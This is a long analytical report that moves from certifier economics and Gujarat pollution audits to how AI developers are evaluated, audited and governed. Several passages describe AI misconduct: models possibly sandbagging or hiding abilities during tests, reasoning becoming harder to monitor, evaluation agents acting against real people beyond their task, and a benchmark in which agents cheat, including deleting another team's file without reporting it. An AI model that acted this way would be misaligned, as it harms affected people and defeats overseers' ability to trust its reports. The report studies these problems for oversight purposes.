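Becchetti and Huybrechts use a model of competition to explain why a profit-seeking company only partly copies the pioneers. In an invented example, a company offers 100 drinkers ordinary coffee at €4 a packet, and a nonprofit offers them fair coffee at €5. The drinkers feel some guilt about ordinary coffee and would pay extra to avoid it, in amounts spread evenly between nothing and €2. The 50 who would pay less than €1 extra buy from the company, which makes a profit of 80 cents a packet, or €40 in total.

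Now the company adopts a modest standard. This costs it 20 cents a packet and reduces each drinker's guilt by up to 60 cents, so it keeps everyone who would have paid less than €1.60. It sells 80 packets at a profit of 60 cents each and earns €48. If it matched the nonprofit completely, at a cost of 65 cents a packet, it would win all 100 drinkers but earn only €15. Growers gain something from the company's partial imitation, but only because the company had to compete with the nonprofit.

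In the model, the company also has little reason to make shoppers care more about growers, because fair products tend to have low margins. The pioneers did most to make shoppers care, through campaigns and in their shops. If they disappeared, demand for fair trade might grow more slowly or weaken, and for-profit sellers would have less reason to meet even the modest standard. Nonprofit nursing homes may have a similar effect on their for-profit rivals.

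### How little a certifier may reveal

A certifier also has interests, and sellers usually pay its fees. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose 100 sellers each have one item, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and buyers cannot tell the items apart. If the certifier charges $25 to examine an item and publish its exact value, only sellers with items worth more than $50 will pay. A seller whose item is worth exactly $50 would keep $25 after the fee, the same as he would get without a certificate, because uncertified items are then worth $25 on average. The certifier earns $1,250, the most it can earn in this example by charging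 a single fee for exact grades.

Instead, the certifier could grant every applicant the same mark and charge $49. Buyers will pay $50 for a marked item, which is the average value. A seller who turned up without the mark would look as if he had something to hide, and buyers might assume that his item was worthless. All 100 sellers therefore pay, even those with the best goods, and the certifier earns $4,900. Buyers have learned nothing about which items are better, and the sellers have handed over almost everything they earned. (If some items were dangerous or otherwise worth less than nothing, the certifier would refuse those, which is where the minimal standard comes from.)

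*Intermediaries Revisited* notes that legal scholars usually rely on reputation to keep certifiers accurate. A reputation for accuracy would not help in this example, because the certifier's mark is already completely accurate but covers very little.

Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. If a second certifier offered exact grades for $10, the owner of a $90 item would keep $80 instead of $1 and would switch. As the best sellers leave, the average value of items with the old mark falls, which gives the next best sellers a reason to leave too.

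Even a certifier that reveals little may improve what sellers produce. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) presents a later model in which the seller chooses the product's quality. In this model, having a certifier raises quality, but by less than if buyers had full information.

However, Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier that aims to inform the public may also prefer a simple pass mark or other broad grades, because sellers of middling quality will apply for a pass but not for a published score of 60. In the example above, exact grading left half the sellers uncertified. It is therefore hard to judge a certifier's motives from how much it publishes.

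### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Lizzeri's certifier keeps to its own rules, and sellers cannot pay it for a better result, but industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat evidently could pay their auditors for one. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

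Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

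Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges repeated the readings at the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent.

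Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that still paid them directly. The same firms cheated less when cheating became less profitable, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is what the logic of the nondistribution constraint suggests, even though the auditors were private firms that kept their profits.

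Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The result probably also depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

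The study cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every selected plant received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had a separate effect. The researchers also think each part depended on the others. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if someone repeated the readings, and without repeat readings, an auditor could take a generous fee and still report inaccurately.

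Gujarat also shows that competition between certifiers can do harm. Certifiers in Lizzeri's model compete by revealing more, but those in Gujarat competed for plants that wanted cheap, favourable reports, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. The incentives differ because shoppers will pay more for a product with a more informative mark, while a plant that needs a report only to satisfy the regulator gains nothing from a stricter auditor.

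India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require that auditors be randomly assigned to projects. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to let project owners keep choosing their auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

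### Whether the certifier must be a nonprofit

Buyers cannot easily check whether a certifier's report is honest, so the trust theory predicts nonprofit certifiers for the same reason it predicts nonprofit nursing homes. The diamond institute and fair trade both fit this prediction. At FLO, a nonprofit association wrote the standards and supported producers, while a legally separate company, FLO-Cert, carried out certification.

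If the demand for nonprofit trust moves from sellers to certifiers, a much smaller organisation can meet it. In Europe in 2003–04, the labelling organisations had 113 paid staff, compared with 851 at the specialist importers, and the labelling organisations' marks covered about nine-tenths of fair trade sales. Most of the fair trade goods shoppers bought therefore carried a nonprofit's mark, but anyone who measured the nonprofit share by who sold the coffee would conclude that shoppers had almost stopped relying on nonprofits.

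But nonprofit status did not stop FLO from relaxing its standards. The nondistribution constraint keeps managers from taking the profit on a new licence. A sincere manager may still accept a lower standard to certify a multinational, because this brings more growers into the scheme as well as more business to the labelling organisation. Fair Trade USA, another nonprofit, left the international system in 2011 and opened its coffee label to plantations with hired labour. It argued that this would help poor farmers and workers who could not join cooperatives. Doherty and Davies worried that it would weaken the democratic structures that had brought growers some of the clearest benefits.

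Some certifiers have managed without nonprofit status. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as electrical appliances for safety, was a nonprofit until 2012, when it moved its testing business into a for-profit company. That company has been publicly traded since 2024, though a nonprofit still controls it. Reputation is probably a stronger check on this kind of certifier than on a fair trade label. If a certified toaster catches fire, its owner will notice and investigators may trace the fault, but a coffee drinker can't taste whether the grower received the premium.

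Reputation works less well when mistakes take years to appear. Credit rating agencies are for-profit companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Both agencies had reputations to protect, so reputation alone did not remove the effect of who paid.

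American company auditors are also for-profit firms that depend on fees from the companies they audit. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress kept this arrangement in 2002 but created a nonprofit corporation to oversee the auditors. The corporation decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. It checks the certifiers, whereas the nonprofit that diamond buyers rely on examines the stones itself. In Gujarat, a public regulator and a group of researchers checked the auditors for two years, using a central fund and a few engineering colleges.

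## What evaluations and audits of AI developers verify

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could test an auditor's honesty by measuring the smoke from the same chimney again. An AI company's claim to be safe is harder to check, partly because "safe" can mean several things.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to read patients' records and draft letters to their doctors. The hospital needs to know how the model behaves now, for example whether it invents diagnoses or puts one patient's details in another's letter. It also needs to know how well the records and the model are protected from theft. The company that developed the model has probably published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and the hospital may wonder whether the company follows it. The hospital will also depend on the company for years, so it has reason to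 care what the company would do if a safety problem turned up a week before a launch it badly needed.

An outside examiner can learn something about a company's current behaviour, security and compliance with the framework, but nobody can inspect a decision the company has not yet made, such as what it will choose in the week before a future launch.

### Who does the checking

The American government tests AI models through a small division of the Commerce Department. The division was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

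Companies let the centre test their models under voluntary agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that the examiners can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses to help plan a cyberattack may still be able to, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal.

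The British government's testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) examine cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI works with developers by agreement, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on them.

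American states began by requiring AI companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of the most advanced models publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit, but developers must disclose the extent to which they use outsiders to assess their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

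The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models). These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a company has looked for a qualified one and cannot find one. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

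Private evaluators mostly depend on AI companies to invite them. METR, a research nonprofit, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies also gave METR model access and tokens, which in effect let it use the models for free. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, points out that companies that let outsiders test models before release have done so voluntarily.

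The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, studies what a proper audit of AI companies would involve but does not conduct audits itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and the highest is meant to be reliable enough to support a treaty between governments that do not trust each other.

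On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. The commitments include independent audits and internal controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

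A company can also pay to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, such as by assigning responsibility for risks and keeping records. An independent certifier checks the management system and usually returns every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

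| Check | What it examines | Who chooses and pays the examiner | Access | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models, mainly for national security risks | US government | Models before release, often without full safeguards | Government and the developer; little is public | The developer may make changes; there is no published penalty |
| AISI | Models and their safeguards | UK government | By agreement, including before release | The developer; the public sees part | Advice to the developer |
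| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | No outside audit required; the state enforces | Documents, and what employees report | The public sees frameworks; the state sees incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, or more for repeat violations in New York |
| SB 315 | Developers, through an annual audit | Presumably the developer | No audits until 2028 | No audits until 2028 | Depends on state enforcement |
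| EU rules | Models and how developers manage risk | The developer for outside evaluators; the AI Office for its own | Documents and, on request, the model | Mainly the AI Office | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher; the Commission can order a model off the market |
| METR | Models and some internal systems | METR, with access and tokens from developers | By agreement, sometimes to confidential material | The public, after any redactions | Bad publicity |
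| White House accord | Safety practices | The developer | Up to the developer and auditor | No publication rule announced | No legal penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system | The developer | Records and staff | Buyers see the certificate, seldom the full report | The certifier refuses or withdraws the certificate |

### How a model behaves now

Government testers and private evaluators mostly study a model's current behaviour. They give it tasks, watch what it does and infer what it would do in other situations. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this with formal verification, in which a mathematical proof covers every case.

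The hospital shows the weakness of testing with examples. Suppose its model puts the wrong patient's details in one letter out of every 10,000. An examiner who reads 1,000 test letters has a 90 per cent chance of finding no such errors. At the same error rate, a group of hospitals that sends 50,000 letters a week would have about five leaks a week.

A larger test would catch that fault, as long as the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model that could recognise a test might do better during it, like a nursing home that brings in extra staff for an inspection, or it might hide an ability that would worry the examiner. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the model is not holding back.

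METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its testing of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR used AI to review the reasoning that the model wrote out as it worked, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore rested partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on information from OpenAI.

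AI models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, and other methods cannot yet fully replace it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving system have weakened faster than AISI expected.

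This also affects oversight after release. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI treats auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents as parts of the same job. If the audit and the monitor both rely on reading the model's reasoning, they can fail together, so the hospital can't count on the monitor to catch what the audit missed. A second check is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence.

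METR has found that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

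At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. If five people (a number invented for illustration) have to attempt each task to establish how long it takes, a 27-hour task needs 135 hours of skilled work. A year later the examiner would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and five people would take 1,350 hours over each one. Examiners could use shorter tasks, but they can't distinguish between good models with a test that all of them pass. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what people would want an AI to do well, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth running.

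Testing for dangerous abilities can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluation work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The precautions were sensible, but they meant that for some weeks a leading public examiner did not run the tests that mattered most for cyber risk.

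A test just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. A test before release is still in time for the hospital, which does not use the model until then, but the model can affect everyone else as soon as the company starts running it. SB 53 covers a little of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally.

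Testing is still useful despite these limits. If an examiner finds that a model can help with an attack, that finding is definite and the company can respond to it. If the examiner finds no such ability, it is much harder to conclude that the danger is absent.

### Whether anyone could steal it

A "security" check can test how well an AI model can hack, or how easily someone could hack the company that made it. The voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 tests models' hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Its results provide little information about the companies' own security.

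A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards, so even excellent results in a behaviour test offer no protection once the weights are stolen. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a description doesn't show that the protections work. The EU rules require adequate protection for models with systemic risk.

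Outsiders can test some of an AI company's security measures by trying to break in, which companies in many industries already pay specialists to do. An older certificate for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, works much like the one for AI management. So security is probably the part of an AI company that ordinary auditors are best prepared to examine. But a government with more people and three years to try might still break in where a team failed after three weeks.

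AI companies increasingly let AI agents work on their computers, so they also have to guard against their own systems. METR has tested how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor such agents by acting as an attacker. Few outsiders get this kind of access, which brings them closer to the company's day-to-day operations, something tests of a finished model cannot show.

The hospital would see little of the evidence from any security audit. A full report on the weak points would help a thief, so the company has a good reason to publish only the conclusion. It could give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing report, and an outside reader could not tell whether that was the real motive.

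### Whether the company keeps its published promises

Suppose a company's framework says that it will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and that a named executive must approve the result before release. An auditor can check the order of these steps without understanding how AI works, by comparing the dates of the test, the approval and the release. If the approval came two days after the release, the company broke its promise.

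Compliance is harder to audit when a company's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards. The auditor can confirm that a committee discussed the safeguards and recorded its reasons, but has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Child-care regulators had the same problem, because they could count carers but could not write a rule about kindness. Failures are easier to find when a framework sets firm dates and thresholds, so a company that wants to avoid a bad audit has some reason to keep its framework vague.

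California makes the promise partly enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A published promise therefore no longer depends only on the company's reputation. The state still has to detect violations, and without a required audit it relies largely on incident reports and employees who speak up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices as it implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

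Illinois will add someone to inspect the companies. The accord's auditors should start sooner, but their position is less secure. The companies choose them, and no law specifies what they must examine or whether outsiders may read their findings. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, and none of the accord's published deadlines covers the reforms that worked there. Under one deadline, each company is to aim to have an independent board committee on compliance meet by the end of January 2027. That committee could protect an auditor from managers who dislike the findings, if its members are willing.

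An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that the company has a working process for identifying risks, recording decisions and correcting mistakes, which gives the hospital some protection against disorganisation. But the company sets many of its own aims within that process, so two firms with very different attitudes to danger could both earn the certificate honestly.

In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to deal with new dangers. Deeper access let METR see confidential evidence that no public test could have supplied. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

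Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and say that there had been redactions and whether they mattered. This is fair in some ways, since readers learn that something is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When experts who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, readers who have not seen it have to trust the experts' judgement as well as their honesty.

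Government examiners are not paid by the companies they test, so they avoid the problem that Gujarat had, but they face other doubts. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISSI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, so the same officials have to keep companies cooperative and tell them bad news.

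Secrecy makes these doubts harder to settle. In September the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test involves classified information about weapons. But buyers who do not know what a model had to do to pass can infer very little from a government test.

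### What the company would do when safety is expensive

A perfect record of compliance might still mislead the hospital. Suppose the company has delayed three launches for further tests, as its framework requires, and each delay cost it $1 million. Now a fourth model fails a test, and fixing the fault would cost $500 million and forfeit a year's lead over a rival. The earlier delays show that the company will pay $1 million for safety, but they are weak evidence about whether it will pay $500 million.

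A small fine does not change this calculation much. At California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the company would save $499 million by breaking its promise, even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of turnover, so a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, which is more than the delay would cost. But if the company thought it had only a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the expected fine would fall to $300 million, less than the cost of the delay. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market could then matter more than the fine.

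A company may be able to change its promise instead of breaking it. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. An honest auditor could therefore report full compliance both before and after a company lowered its standard.

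Letting companies revise their promises is reasonable, because researchers learn more about the dangers and a rule that made sense for last year's models may waste effort on this year's. But an audit of compliance checks only whether a company is keeping its current promise. It doesn't show how long the promise will last, which matters to anyone worried about how the company will act under pressure.

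An auditor could still look for indirect evidence. She might ask who can stop a launch, whether that person's pay depends on launching, and whether the board has ever sided with the safety team when much was at stake. She could also read the minutes of a decision that cost the company a significant amount of money. The hospital would learn more from these than from a well-kept file of routine approvals, although the people who made that decision may have left before the next one. Legal protection for employees who report dangers may also be more useful than it looks, because an employee can notice that managers have stopped listening to the safety team some time before there is a broken rule for an auditor to find.

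None of the checks in the table verifies the future decision. Some make certain choices more expensive or easier to discover, and a government could go further by taking the choice away. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

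Under such a law the hospital would have less need to predict whether the company would hold back a dangerous model, much as a depositor with insurance has less need to study the bank. It would instead depend on the regulator's tests to detect the danger, and on the regulator to insist on a delay even when that hurt the country as well as the company. Requiring approval before release would also not prevent a model from causing harm while the company was still training it.

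## Whether verification would remove the advantage of constrained AI developers

The hospital cannot inspect a decision that an AI company has not yet made, but it can find out who will make it and what they stand to gain. It may therefore favour a constrained AI developer, a company whose charter or governance limits shareholder control or profit-seeking, whether or not the company is allowed to distribute profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known examples. If their governance reassures the hospital as nonprofit status might reassure the daughter, evaluations and audits could remove any advantage this gives them.

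### What limits Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must also serve a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

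In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain what changes when a company is a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he would run it unfairly. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider that concern. But the law doesn't fix how much weight they must give it, and experts told the Associated Press, which wrote the report, that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

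Much therefore depends on who the directors are. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven, although filling one of those four seats requires a further approval. The trustees choose new trustees and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

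A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders controls the election of the other three directors. It holds a single share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so the public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no general vote. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

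Hwang and Lund described Anthropic as controlled by a charitable trust. Since the share sale in November 2026, it is more accurate to say that the trust and the founders share control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. Under the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California Attorney General, 2025), the foundation's board appoints and can remove the corporation's directors as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock, which only that board can decide to give up. The MOU also requires the foundation and the corporation to have the same mission.

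OpenAI's rule on safety is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. If a safety delay would cost $500 million, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard shareholders' loss, which Anthropic's directors could weigh against the danger.

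But Transformer also reported that nearly the same people sat on both of OpenAI's boards. If one board wanted to launch the model, most of its directors would have to overrule their own decision as members of the other board to stop it.

### Profits, pledges and bills

Neither company is subject to the nondistribution constraint. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 could have sold them at the next day's close of $88.91 and kept the gain, and so could the people who run the company.

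Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. A founder who keeps that pledge, and does not care where the donated money goes, values an extra dollar of shares at 20 cents. In Ghatak's example, the nonprofit care home's director valued a dollar of perquisites more highly, at 30 cents, but the sums here are far larger. A decision that raised the share price by 1 per cent would add about $200 million to the founder's holding, of which the founder would keep $40 million, whereas the director could gain $600 a month from each resident.

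The trustees are closer to the directors of a nonprofit, since they elect most of the board and have no share in the profits. In effect, Anthropic has applied a version of the nondistribution constraint to the trustees but not to the company.

Even a trustee who had nothing to gain from profits and cared only about the mission might hesitate over a long delay if it threatened Anthropic's ability to pay for its work. Zinner reports that Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, under contracts that fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company is in no immediate danger, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale.

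### Who might pay for the constraint

Anthropic's sales alone cannot show whether it has a trust advantage. Its revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, more slowly than before. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to unpopular Claude models, a strong rival from OpenAI and rules on how long Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had held the right to elect a board majority since February, so a change in governance does not explain the slowdown. Some customers may still have chosen Anthropic because of the Trust, but product quality evidently affects sales a great deal.

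A researcher could isolate the effect on business customers by offering similar companies the same model at the same price and varying only what they learn about who controls its maker. Sales figures cannot isolate it, because real customers also see the brand and try the product. The size of any advantage among businesses is therefore unknown, and consumer sales have the same problem. Permut's survey is a reason to doubt the advantage, since most people in it said they would not care whether a nursing home was labelled nonprofit, and a trust that elects four of seven directors is much harder to explain than that label.

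If Shaviro is right that buyers trust some nonprofits because of the people who work in them, the advantage may begin with recruitment. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* provides a little evidence. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue as personal donations from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. Some of Anthropic's staff evidently care enough about outside checks to pay for them. But they may have joined for the research or the salary, and a few rich donors could account for most of the money. Stronger evidence would be recruits accepting lower pay to work under the trust, or leaving when it lost power.

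For investors, the constraint looks more like a cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that the duty to balance profit against other interests could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated governance as one of the factors that would affect the price. It gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the details were public, but said the filing could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5.

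Anthropic raised money despite any discount. Investors often accept having few votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that, since 1980, shares of technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. But founders of promising companies can more easily insist on unequal votes, so the finding does not show that investors like them. It is also weak evidence of how investors view a duty to serve the public.

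Older constrained organisations, such as nonprofit health plans and mutual banks, lost ground for several reasons, and one of the main ones was that they could not sell ordinary shares when they needed to grow. A constrained AI developer can, as Anthropic's success in raising capital shows, so it might keep its market share even if customers stopped caring about its charter.

Governments have given the clearest sign that they value constraints on AI developers. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring only after the company accepted conditions that kept the nonprofit in control. One stated aim was to stop financial interests from diluting the safety mission. But her insistence on these conditions doesn't show that a government department would pay more for a model because of them. She also had to make sure that the nonprofit was treated fairly in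 the deal, which gave her a reason to protect it whatever customers thought.

### A rating for the product itself

A hospital worried about an AI agent cheating can look for evidence about the agent and ignore its developer. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes many models' results on tests it writes itself. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

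One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one case, an agent had to free space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

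| Model | Developer | Constrained developer? | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | No | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | No | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | No | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | No | 62.8% |

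If the hospital ran 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's each week, Astra would cheat on about 8, Fable 5.2 on 41 and Grok 4.7 on 509. The hospital could choose Astra based on these rates without knowing about the OpenAI Foundation.

Hansmann and Ben-Ner made the general argument that the trust advantage of nonprofits can erode, and applying it to AI charters is an inference. According to InternetUA, one of Gray Swan's aims is to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models. Such help would let businesses rely less on who made a model, but Gray Swan does not claim that ratings make a charter unnecessary.

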